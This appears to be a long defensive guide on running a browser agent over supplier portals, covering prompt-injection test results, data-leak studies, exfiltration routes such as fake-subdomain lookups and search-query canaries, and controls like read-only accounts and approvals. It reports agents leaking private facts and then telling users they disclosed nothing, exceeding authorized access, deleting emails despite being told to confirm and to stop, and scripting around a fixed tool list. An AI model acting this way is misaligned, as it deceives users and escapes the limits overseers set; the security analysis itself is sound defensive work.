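| Attacker and safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
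| Stronger Shade, no probes | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, input probes on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The stronger Shade had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The model and the scenarios were the same, so a model that had seemed robust became easy to attack once the attacker improved. The probes stopped most attempts, but with 200 tries the attacker still succeeded in every scenario.

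Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, while a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target works and risks detection with every attempt. This is fair, but it applies less to portals than to many other targets. A criminal with access to a customer's account can see how the portal displays an order note. They could then copy that page, buy access to a popular agent, test attacks in private and post only the version that works.

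Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, and called it more resistant than Opus 5 in the launch announcement. But Anthropic also cautions in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. The injection tests showed no such decline from Opus 5, so a distributor should not assume that they cover every way such instructions can reach the model.

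Text pasted into the agent's instructions is one possible gap. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the new model needs different handling from Opus 5. The distributor might create this situation by accident. If a program inserts yesterday's unanswered order notes into this morning's task, a customer's words reach the model in the distributor's own message. The program should keep such notes separate from the task.

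### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimism on the zero successful attacks in Anthropic's 129 environments. That optimism has some basis. Anthropic still described prompt injection as far from solved when it released Opus 4.5. Since then, the best models have become much harder to hijack, and the safeguards around them stop most of the attacks that still fool the model. If a distributor's agent uses a current model with both layers of protection and visits only 12 known portals, it is unlikely to follow a crude instruction that someone copied from the internet.

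The case that prompt injection is solved is much weaker. Results with the stronger Shade attacker show that a low attack success rate against one attacker can become a high rate against the next. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That is plausible as long as models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. A conventional program can keep the two apart by design, but a model has to learn the difference and can get it wrong.

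The most capable model is not always the safest. In the browser test, Mythos 5 was far easier to hijack than Sonnet 5. The distributor also may not get the model it chose. When a safety filter for hacking or biology flags a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model. In the browser test without probes, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in attempts that had switched to an older model, 20 of them to Opus 4.8. A distributor of electrical parts will rarely trigger those filters, but an attacker might try to trigger them on purpose.

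Buyers have less evidence about many other products. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that model makers had published by early summer 2026. It found that Anthropic had reported injection tests for four kinds of environment. OpenAI had tested one kind, using known attacks, and reported a single score, while Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Attackers can choose among products and need not pick the best defended, as the BioShocking demonstration of June 2026 showed by targeting six AI browsers and extensions.

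A distributor can rely less on any of these figures by giving the agent less to read. None of the eight fields comes from an order note, a message or an attachment, so a program can remove those parts of the page before it reaches the model. If the notes matter, a separate model without a browser or a login can sort them into a few fixed categories, such as "new delivery date", "question" or "other", and an employee can then read the originals. A malicious note could still end up in the wrong category, but it could not make that model take actions in the portal.

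## How confidential data leaves the portal

An agent that copies data out of a portal also leaves extra copies along the way. Even without an attacker, some of these reach companies that should never see them. Suppose the distributor's contract with the manufacturer requires it to keep confidential the 14.75 per hundred it pays for cable clips.

### The copies of one price

Suppose the agent takes 40 steps on this portal and opens the cable clip order at step 5. The program that drives the browser sends the page, including the price, to the model provider as text or a screenshot. If the program also resends the whole history at every later step, the provider receives the price in 36 requests, although the agent opened the order only once.

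| Copy | Who may be able to read it | What decides how long it lasts | Agreement that governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or page text on the agent's computer | Whoever administers that computer | When the program deletes its temporary files | The distributor's own rules, or the vendor's contract for a cloud browser |
| Requests to the model provider | The provider's systems, and staff who investigate faults or abuse | The provider's terms for that product | The contract of whoever holds the account with the provider |
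| Agent vendor's logs and session recordings | The vendor's support staff and its hosting company | The vendor's settings | The distributor's contract with the vendor |
| Agent's memory | Later runs of the agent | Often nothing, until somebody deletes it | The contract of whoever stores it |
| Output file | Everyone with access to the folder or the accounting system | The distributor's own habits | The confidentiality clause with the manufacturer |
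| Next website | Its operator, and sometimes its other users | That operator | The website's terms |

A model provider can have different terms for how long it keeps the price on its servers, depending on whether the agent uses its consumer app, a business account or the API. It may also keep requests longer if an abuse filter has flagged them. If the agent's vendor holds the account, the distributor has no contract with the provider, so it has to ask the vendor which product it uses and under which terms, and whether deleting a session also deletes the screenshots and backups.

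The longer the vendor keeps screenshots, the more a thief can take. The agent takes 480 steps a morning across the 12 portals. Assuming the vendor saves a screenshot of each step and keeps it for 30 days, it holds about 10,000 of the distributor's screenshots at any time. If it kept them for only one day, a break-in would expose at most 480.

### Collecting more than the task needs

The distributor wants eight fields from each order line. If a portal displays 20 columns, an agent reading a page of 50 lines sends the model 1,000 values when the task requires only 400. The other 600 can include data far more sensitive than prices. In a portal like Workday's, where suppliers to hospitals can search orders by patient ID, an agent checking on a late delivery could send a list of patients to the model provider.

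Data minimization means using sensitive information only where a task requires it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, using 246 tasks on copies of an online shop, GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. Each agent received a chat or email thread with the information it needed and private facts it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change, and the thread also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Another model then judged whether the agent had revealed any of the private facts.

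| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions | Tasks completed | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

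The privacy instructions listed what counts as sensitive and included worked examples. They helped every model protect sensitive data, but every model also completed fewer tasks, mostly because it refused harmless ones. All six models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Removing irrelevant data before the agent sees it can work better than asking the agent to ignore it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, using three older OpenAI models. The shopping requests included irrelevant personal details, such as a divorce, which the agents revealed about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through typed text. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Deleting the irrelevant details by hand made leaks less of a concern and raised task success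 by up to 17.9%.

The distributor can have a program delete the unneeded columns before the page reaches the model. This is easy with the page structure or accessibility tree but harder with a screenshot, where the program has to cover part of the image.

Even then, the agent can look for more data. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that missing information leads agents to open sources they can reach but are not authorized to use. If a net price is blank, for example, the distributor's agent might open the special pricing agreements, which list every price the manufacturer has granted. In the *GapLeak* tests, telling agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced disclosure, and it also lowered task success.

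### Mixing two companies' data

An extraction error can disclose confidential data. On a platform like Coupa, the agent can file one customer's orders under another's name. If the distributor's software then emails each customer a weekly summary of its open orders, one customer receives another's prices.

Shared memory can cause the same problem weeks later. Suppose the agent saves a note that "the customer pays 21.30 per hundred for cable clips" without recording which customer. A later run could put that price in a quote to someone else. It is safest to start each customer's run with an empty history and write its data to a separate file. A program can then reject any row whose customer name, copied from the page, doesn't match the customer the file belongs to.

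The agent's vendor can also mix customers' data if it stores what its agents learn about a portal in a memory that all its customers share. A note about where to find the "Export" button is harmless, but a note with an example price could reveal one customer's pricing to the others.

### A price in a message to a competitor

Suppose the distributor tells its agent to check its cable clip orders and then ask a competing manufacturer for a better offer. The agent reads the price of 14.75 per hundred in the first manufacturer's portal, then writes in the competitor's portal, "We currently pay 14.75 per hundred. Can you improve on that?" The message is a sensible way to negotiate, but it breaks the confidentiality clause. The competitor now has the price in its own system, where the distributor can't delete it.

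Agents leak most in free-text fields like this one. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that at least one model revealed private information on 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post and 22 of 42 that involved a contact form, but on only one of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The privacy instructions reduced the forum count to 18 but the contact form count only to 16. Of these tasks, filling in a contact form is the closest to writing a portal message.

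A filter could stop any message that contains a price from another portal, but the agent can also reveal what it knows by choosing an option on a form. For example, the second manufacturer's quote form might ask what discount level the buyer has with its current supplier, and offer "Standard", "Silver", "Gold" and "Prefer not to say". An agent that has just seen "Gold" in the first portal may select it.

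*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent first did a task on one website that exposed it to a private fact, such as the user's subscription tier. It then went to a second website with one option for each possible tier and a neutral option that worked just as well. The user had told the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website.

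The agents picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions and the neutral one in 31.2%. Agents that went straight to the second website picked the neutral option 87.2% of the time. The experiment shuffled the options and varied the private fact to rule out a preference for certain options. When a given option didn't match what agents had read, they chose it in only 1.2% of sessions.

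The main measure in the study is a leakage score, the difference in percentage points between two rates:

score = 100 × (rate of choosing the matching option after seeing the fact − rate of choosing it without seeing the fact).

Account settings, personal attributes and links to specific items had leakage scores between 72.8 and 95.6, while the name of the user's bank scored only 2.6. A discount level resembles a subscription tier, so it probably leaks easily too. Scores averaged 70.7 when the first task required the agent to use the private fact and 32.0 when it didn't. The higher average is more relevant to the distributor's agent, because it has to use the prices it reads.

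The agents' assurances were unreliable. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote before reaching the second website that it must not share what it had learned, but it leaked the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

The test websites were simple and artificial, and the agents kept their full history from one site to the next. The most direct remedy for the distributor is to start the agent with an empty history at each portal, so that it has no other manufacturer's price to reveal. An agent restarted this way can't compare manufacturers, but the distributor can split such tasks into two runs. One collects the prices, and the other, which receives only the part number and quantity, writes to the second manufacturer.

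### Why the browser doesn't stop it

An agent can read a price in one manufacturer's portal, keep it in its history and type it into another manufacturer's portal. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this because it restricts scripts, and no script is involved. Closing the first tab doesn't help, since the price is also in the agent's history. Using a separate, isolated browser for each portal doesn't help either if the agent keeps one history across them.

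The same-origin policy allows people to copy and paste between websites because they presumably know what they are doing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the policy should cover an agent's transfers because they are automated. They tested five browsers with built-in agents and six models, and found that data regularly crossed between origins, with or without an attack. In one harmless-looking case, a page displayed part of another website in a frame. When the user asked the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box, the agent included the other website's data.

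The paper's remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and copies the label to whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to type labelled data into a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and prompts the user. In the paper's test, this eliminated the violations and added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time. However, the distributor's agent works before the office opens, so each prompt would wait until a clerk arrives.

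### Removal by an attacker

An attacker who has planted instructions in a portal can turn these accidental flows into theft. In *EIA*, an early study of agents that are now obsolete, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) inserted malicious content into web pages and tested it on 177 steps of realistic tasks that involved personal data. The attack captured a specific piece of personal data in up to 70% of cases and the user's full request in 16%.

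In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a more general analysis, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context (the agent's history and local state), third-party servers such as the model provider's, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between these zones in four unsafe ways.

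| Class of violation | What happens | Portal example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent reads a malicious order note |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a website enters the chat context, and often the model provider's servers | The agent reads the 14.75 |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | The agent uses its context to change the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent follows a login link in the note and ends up in the attacker's account, where it uploads the day's invoices |
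| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the price |

Each is limited by itself, and the distributor's agent can't do its work without the second. The danger comes from combining them. In a malicious note (INJECTION), an attacker tells the agent to look up the net price (CTX_IN) and open an address that ends in that number (CTX_OUT). The attacker then reads the price in their own web server's log. Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several browsers but gave no success rates. It did not name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

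Trail of Bits proposes running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This prevents CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but it also means the agent isn't logged in to any account. The user can log in again inside that browser, and the distributor would then use a separate browser for each portal. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent in a fresh browser on the user's own machine can still access local files, so yesterday's price list shouldn't be on the computer that runs the agent.

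Another proposal is to replace broad tools, such as one that fetches any page, with one narrow tool per service. Trail of Bits considers this restrictive because a general agent might need dozens of tools, but the distributor needs 12. A browser can help counter INJECTION by showing the user the exact text it is about to give the model, including text that is invisible on the page, though Trail of Bits itself expects people to approve long documents without reading them.

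For the longer term, it recommends separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, as CaMeL does, and extending the same-origin policy to agents.

### Limits on where an agent may read and write

The extended policy keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat:

- With no origin on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
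- With two or more, it may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

This restriction would have stopped the message to the competing manufacturer, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Many portals send users to a separate domain to log in, so the agent would have two origins on its list before it opened an order. Each attached file counts as another origin, so opening one PDF invoice would end the run. The distributor would have to log in outside the agent's chat and handle attachments with another program.

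Google chose a looser rule for the agent in Chrome. In a design published in December 2025, each task has one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A component that doesn't see the web pages' content decides whether a new origin is relevant enough to add. This keeps the agent away from unrelated websites, but lets it carry data from any origin it can read to any origin where it can type. If the task involves both manufacturers' portals, the price can still reach the competitor.

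Data can also leak through permitted websites. Trail of Bits got around a list of allowed domains by having the agent open a nonexistent address such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`. The browser still has to look up the name, and anyone who can monitor unencrypted lookups can read the data in it. In another attack, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with a very rare phrase, and the attacker watched for that phrase in Google's tool for website owners. An exact list of full host names would stop the first attack, and the distributor's agent doesn't need a search engine, so Google can be left off the list.

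A list of origins can't stop a leak that stays within one website. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram that made the agent collect the victim's contact names, which it could send back through Instagram's chat. In a portal, an order note could contain an instruction to reply with the net prices on the agent's other orders. On a platform like Coupa, all customers may share one origin, so a rule about origins would not separate one customer's prices from another's.

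Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, therefore attach labels to individual parts of a page. Each label specifies whether the content is trustworthy and which origins may receive it. As the agent reads, its own set of permitted recipients shrinks to those that every label allows. If it reads a price that only the user and manufacturer A may see, and then one for the user and manufacturer B, the set becomes

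{user, A} ∩ {user, B} = {user},

and from then on the agent needs approval to send anything to either portal. To avoid this, SPIDES first hides restricted values behind placeholders. The agent can copy a placeholder into a permitted destination without seeing the price.

The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's reply whenever the model has read untrusted text. Across five models, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. Many of SOPGuard's gaps are within a single origin. UCM, a defense that hides text written by users, let through 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks. SPIDES stopped all of them and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. Because of the worst-case assumption, these attack rates are useful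 for comparing the defenses but don't predict how often a real agent would leak data.

SPIDES depends on the website's operator to write the labels. On a trusted website, it treats anything without a label as trustworthy and public, so the negotiated price would have no protection on a portal with no labels. None of the 12 portal operators has an obvious reason to add labels. The distributor could get part of the benefit by keeping its own list of confidential fields for each portal and having a program replace their values with placeholders.

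### Agents that read Indian companies' records

Data can also leave through an agent the distributor has never heard of. Several AI model providers told CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluation, according to a notice of 15 October 2026 in the agency's *Advisories*. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material, and exceeded what their tasks authorized. The Straits Times reports in *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) that the agency did not name the providers or the organizations.

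The models used credentials and connection settings that the organizations had left exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, as well as cloud service roles with overly broad permissions. These were not commercial agents collecting orders from portals, and the notice gives no rate, but a distributor's developer could create the same opening by uploading the scraping script with its passwords still inside, or by storing the morning's price file in a folder that any cloud program can open. Agents also found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so the distributor has to replace an exposed credential as well as remove it from view.

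None of the affected organizations noticed the access. In every disclosed case, they learned of it because the provider reviewed its own records. CERT-In also described criminals who used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money and had no reason to report themselves. In those attacks, the time from first access to final damage fell from days to a few hours. A distributor that checks weekly who has opened its price files would find out too late to prevent the damage.

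## Account limits, approvals and alternatives to scraping

The distributor can limit in advance how much damage a bad run could do, which is safer than relying on someone to notice the problem in time. The easiest way is to give the agent a read-only account.

### An account that can only read

With a read-only account, the portal blocks orders, invoices and changes to bank details, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent can still record wrong values or leak prices. Where a portal offers a read-only role, an administrator can set one up in only a few minutes. On SAP Business Network, for example, a supplier can have up to 250 users, each with their own permissions and list of customers, according to SAP Ariba, the SAP unit that runs the network.

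Some portals have a role that comes close. Indiana University's *Delegate Supplier Portal Access* describes a "View Reports Only" role, whose users can read reports but edit only their own profile. The distributor would still have to check that the reports contain all eight fields.

Other portals combine viewing and changing in one permission. Coupa's *Manage Users in the CSP* lists separate "View" and "Manage" permissions for contracts, but "Orders" covers both viewing and managing, and "Invoices" covers creating and sending. The distributor can withhold the separate permissions to confirm order lines, request order changes and edit payment methods. Even then, every user can edit the company's public profile and invite other users with permissions up to their own, so a hijacked agent could invite the attacker.

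The standard role in Tungsten Automation's *Supplier user roles* can view orders and create invoices. Infor's *Supplier Portal user roles* lists only two roles, primary and secondary contact, and both can propose new contracts and items.

A role's name is weak evidence of what it allows. Kamehameha Schools, a school system in Hawaii that uses Oracle's portal, has a role called "Supplier Executive View Only", but its *Job Roles in Supplier Portal* lists acknowledging orders among that role's activities. *Is Supplier Portal Inquiry only roles possible?*, a post on Oracle's user forum, describes trouble setting up an inquiry-only role for orders and supplier profiles. An employee should therefore log in with the agent's account and try every button on a test order that the customer has agreed to.

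If a portal has no read-only role, the distributor may be able to create one. Stryker's *Creating/Editing user roles in the SAP Business Network*, a guide for the medical device maker's suppliers, lists "Invoice Generation" separately from "Inbox and Order Access", so an administrator can grant one without the other. Administrators in Coupa can also limit a user to certain customers or sites, which keeps a mistake with one customer from affecting the rest.

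If the portal has no read-only role, the distributor has to rely on a filter that allows only the kinds of requests recorded during a run that only read data. This is weaker than a read-only role because the filter works only on the distributor's own computer, so a thief who copies the session cookie can bypass it from another one. If the account can also change bank details, a clerk should keep using the portal manually until the operator offers a narrower role.

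### Separating reading from writing

The distributor still has to confirm orders and send invoices. The agent can prepare these actions without carrying them out. For example, it could propose confirming order 5208 for 200 cable clips at 21.30 per hundred, with delivery on 12 March. An ordinary program then checks the proposal and, if it passes, submits it through a second account that the agent can't use.

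The program might apply these rules (the limits are assumptions):

- The price must match the distributor's price list for that customer.
- The warehouse must have enough stock.
- The total must be at most 5,000, and the program confirms at most 20 orders a day.
- The program has no function for changing bank details or inviting users.

Even if an attacker wrote every proposal, the program could commit the distributor to at most 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 a day. The distributor can lower that total by reducing either number. The program can't catch a mistake that satisfies every rule, such as a delivery date the warehouse can't meet.

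The main drawback is maintenance, because without an API the program has to submit through a script, which any redesign of the portal may break. If the distributor confirms orders and sends invoices in five customers' portals, it needs ten scripts, one for each task in each portal. Breakage is less of a problem for scripts that submit data than for scripts that read it, because a clerk can submit the few waiting proposals by hand.

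### Why an instruction is not enough

The program can enforce the limit with a condition such as `if total > 5000: hold`. It never reads the order note, so nothing written there can override the limit. If the distributor instead told the agent never to confirm an order above 5,000, the model would read that instruction along with the order notes and everything else on the page, and might misjudge or ignore it.

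*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor outside the model that recorded what an agent actually did and blocked actions that would break the user's restrictions. For one agent, the monitor cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed the rest.

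A rule enforced outside the agent also fails if it leaves another route open. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), one type of agent had a fixed list of functions on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT services. In 12 tasks, no function returned the data the agent needed, so it created a script on the server to fetch the data.

For this reason, Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting the account rather than the agent's commands. They also suggest that the program holding the credential log every request and block any that aren't on an approved list.

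### Three hundred approvals a day

Fixed rules can't judge everything, so most designs also ask a person to approve the agent's actions. Suppose the agent prepares 200 invoices and 100 order confirmations a day, and a clerk spends 20 seconds on each. That takes

300 × 20 s = 6,000 s = 100 minutes a day.

Twenty seconds is probably too short. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last column shows how long the distributor's 300 decisions would take at the median times.

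| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Time for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 82 min |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 117 min |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 193 min |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 166 min |

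A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each request would fall between the first two rows, where people approved about half of the unsafe requests. With more information, people approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused more harmless ones. If the clerk refused 14.2% of harmless requests, that would wrongly hold up about 43 of 300 harmless actions a day. It is uncertain whether the last screen works better than the full log, because the estimated difference is compatible with no effect.

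The clerk might do worse than the volunteers. Twelve decisions are too few to show how carefully someone would read the two-hundredth request. Half the requests the volunteers saw were also unsafe, whereas the clerk might see one unsafe request a week and stop expecting them. But a clerk who knows the customers may notice an odd order that a volunteer would miss.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these excess actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of approval prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the excess actions went through.

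The rules had so little effect because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually approved the requests. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. The distributor should therefore choose "never" wherever it can and reserve "ask" for cases where the answer varies.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, reports that someone who keeps approving an agent's requests may be tired or in a hurry rather than convinced. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of its browser agent to review confirmation requests carefully, which is good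 advice for one purchase but which few people could follow 300 times a day.

### Approving only the risky actions

The alternative is to ask a person only about actions that could do serious harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that only this one promises both little fatigue and high security. It found no product that used it. The distributor doesn't need software that estimates risk, because a fixed list covers most of what matters:

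- changes to bank details
- sums above 5,000
- first-time actions, such as the first order from a customer or the first delivery to an address.

Suppose these make up 15 of the 300 daily actions and the clerk spends two minutes on each. Suppose that 150 of the year's 75,000 actions are wrong, and that 90 of those are on the list and could do serious harm. The table is based on a hurried clerk approving half of the wrong actions and a careful one approving 24.2%, the lowest rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

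| | Approve everything | Approve only the listed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time per day | 100 min | 30 min |
| Serious errors that get through per year | 45 | 22 |
| Minor errors that get through per year | 30 | 60 |

Requiring approval only for the listed actions lets through slightly more errors in total (82 instead of 75) but half as many serious ones, and it saves 70 minutes a day. This result depends on the clerk using the extra time to check, which for a bank detail means calling the other company on a number the distributor already had.

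An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it by placing ten orders of 4,900 each. The program should also add up each customer's orders for the day and request approval when the sum is too high.

An action can also look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. Because the recipient and file name look fine, the reviewer needs to know what the file contains and where the contents came from.

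The distributor's approval screen should take such facts from the accounting system and the program's log, not from the agent's explanation. Each approval should cover only the exact values shown. If the amount on an invoice changes after the clerk approves it, the program has to request approval again.

### Ways to get the data without scraping

Some of the 12 portals may offer the data in a form that needs no agent.

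| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Misread pages, most failures after a redesign | Changed fields, too many permissions | Programming for each portal |
| EDI | Misread pages, failed portal logins | Wrong mapping between two companies' part numbers | Setup with each partner, network fees |
| Scheduled file export | Misread pages, rows lost while scrolling | Saved filters, renamed columns, data that are hours old | Little, if the portal offers it |
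| WebMCP | Clicking the wrong button | Wrong decisions, malicious text | Development by the portal operator |

Scheduled exports are the most easily overlooked alternative to scraping. SAP Ariba's *How do I run a supplier profile report?* describes how to choose a report type, set a schedule and download the finished file. If a similar report lists open orders, the distributor can import it every morning, though a clerk or a short script may still have to log in and download it.

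Engineers at Google and Microsoft developed WebMCP, a proposed browser standard that lets a web page offer functions to an agent in the browser. A portal could offer `list_open_orders`, which returns rows of data, and `confirm_order`, which takes an order number. The agent could call these functions instead of working out what each element on the page does. But only the portal's operator can add them, and an operator that doesn't want agents using its portal has no reason to add them.

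With an API, EDI or an export, an ordinary program can copy the eight fields without a language model, so no model can misread a price or follow an instruction in an order note. This is the strongest reason to prefer these methods. Comparisons of agents don't measure this benefit, because all the agents use a model and differ only in how it gets the data.

Scraping is often the only option. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs. It recommends using structured requests where they are adequate and the screen where they aren't, with the same rules for both. The distributor might end up with exports from five portals, EDI with two partners and an agent scraping the other five.

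### Agents with APIs and agents with web pages

In *Beyond Browsing* (2024), agents that could call APIs were far more accurate than agents that could only browse. The gap has largely closed since then.

Bechard and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison, between an agent that used web pages and one that wrote its own API requests. It covered 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, a system for managing orders, invoices and stock.

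| Model | Success with web pages | Cost per task | Success with APIs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

Using the API cut the cost by more than half for all four models and made almost no difference to accuracy for three of them. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the platforms. The models are no longer current, so the cost ratio is more useful than the success rates.

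A third agent had only a fixed list of functions and completed 33% to 39% of the tasks. On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something that none of the 83 available functions could do. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the list with one general function for sending any API request, success rose to between 73% and 79% with the two Claude models. A portal that adopts WebMCP but offers only a few narrow functions could limit an agent in the same way. General functions avoid this problem, but a hijacked agent can misuse them in more ways.

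*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared ordinary web pages with interfaces that websites publish for agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering functions to a model. It did not test WebMCP. Agents did 91 shopping tasks in four simulated shops. The average F1 score was 0.67 with ordinary web pages and 0.75 with MCP, and the time per task fell from 291 to 62 seconds. The agents used models from 2025, and the accuracy gap may be smaller with newer ones.

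Tests comparing screen-based and command-line agents on desktop software have had mixed results. In *OpenComputer* (2026), agents that used the screen completed 73% to 75% of 343 tasks, more than an agent that typed commands, but they took at least twice as long. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), the best screen agent completed 59.1% of 440 tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line result rose to 69.3% after the researchers added missing functions. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found differences of at most four points between using the screen and using an API, but its tests involved tasks such as navigating a building.

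The distributor should therefore expect an API to make its agent faster and cheaper, but not necessarily more accurate.

### What an API does not fix

An API key can carry too many permissions, just as a portal account can. Oracle's *Supplier Sales Representative (Job Role)* lists some privileges that allow only GET requests and others that allow every method. If the distributor's program only reads orders, its key should have only the privileges limited to GET. With a broader key, a hijacked agent could send thousands of changes in the time it takes to fill in one web form.

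The model can also misinterpret an API. Bechard and colleagues' agents recorded that the ERPNext setting `so_required` worked the opposite way from its name, so a value of 1 allowed invoices without a sales order. On ServiceNow, a request to act as another user returned a success code but had no effect. An agent using an API therefore still needs to read the data back after every write to check the result.

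Malicious text can also reach a model through data returned by an API, such as an order note, or through function descriptions. Yan warns that no central authority verifies the descriptions of MCP functions, so a harmless-sounding description could hide a dangerous action or contain an injected instruction.

### A trial on one portal

The distributor should start with a single portal, preferably one where a wrong click would do little harm and a clerk already copies the data by hand. Each stage has to succeed before the next begins.

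SAP describes separate production and test accounts for buyers on its network, so a customer may be able to send the distributor test orders. The distributor can use these to test cases that would be risky on live orders, such as a timeout after submission, a permission error, or an order note containing an instruction to open the help page. If the portal has no test version, the agent should skip write actions during testing rather than practise on real orders.

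In the read-only run, the agent reads the live portal with its restricted account for 20 working days and saves its table in a separate folder instead of the accounting system. The clerk keeps entering the data without seeing the agent's table. At 400 values a day, this gives 8,000 values to compare.

When the agent's reading differs from the clerk's, a third person checks the portal. The clerk may have made the mistake, or the order may have changed between the two visits. The agent should save each page it reads so that the checker can see what the portal showed at the time. Counting the clerk's errors as well as the agent's shows whether the agent is more or less accurate than the process it would replace.

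**Error limit.** The distributor sets the limit before the run, because errors are easy to excuse afterwards. It might require no missing orders, no write actions and at most eight wrong values in 8,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 12 portals would produce about five wrong values a morning. If errors are independent, finding eight in 8,000 values gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.18%. But many of the same orders appear every day, so the real uncertainty is larger.

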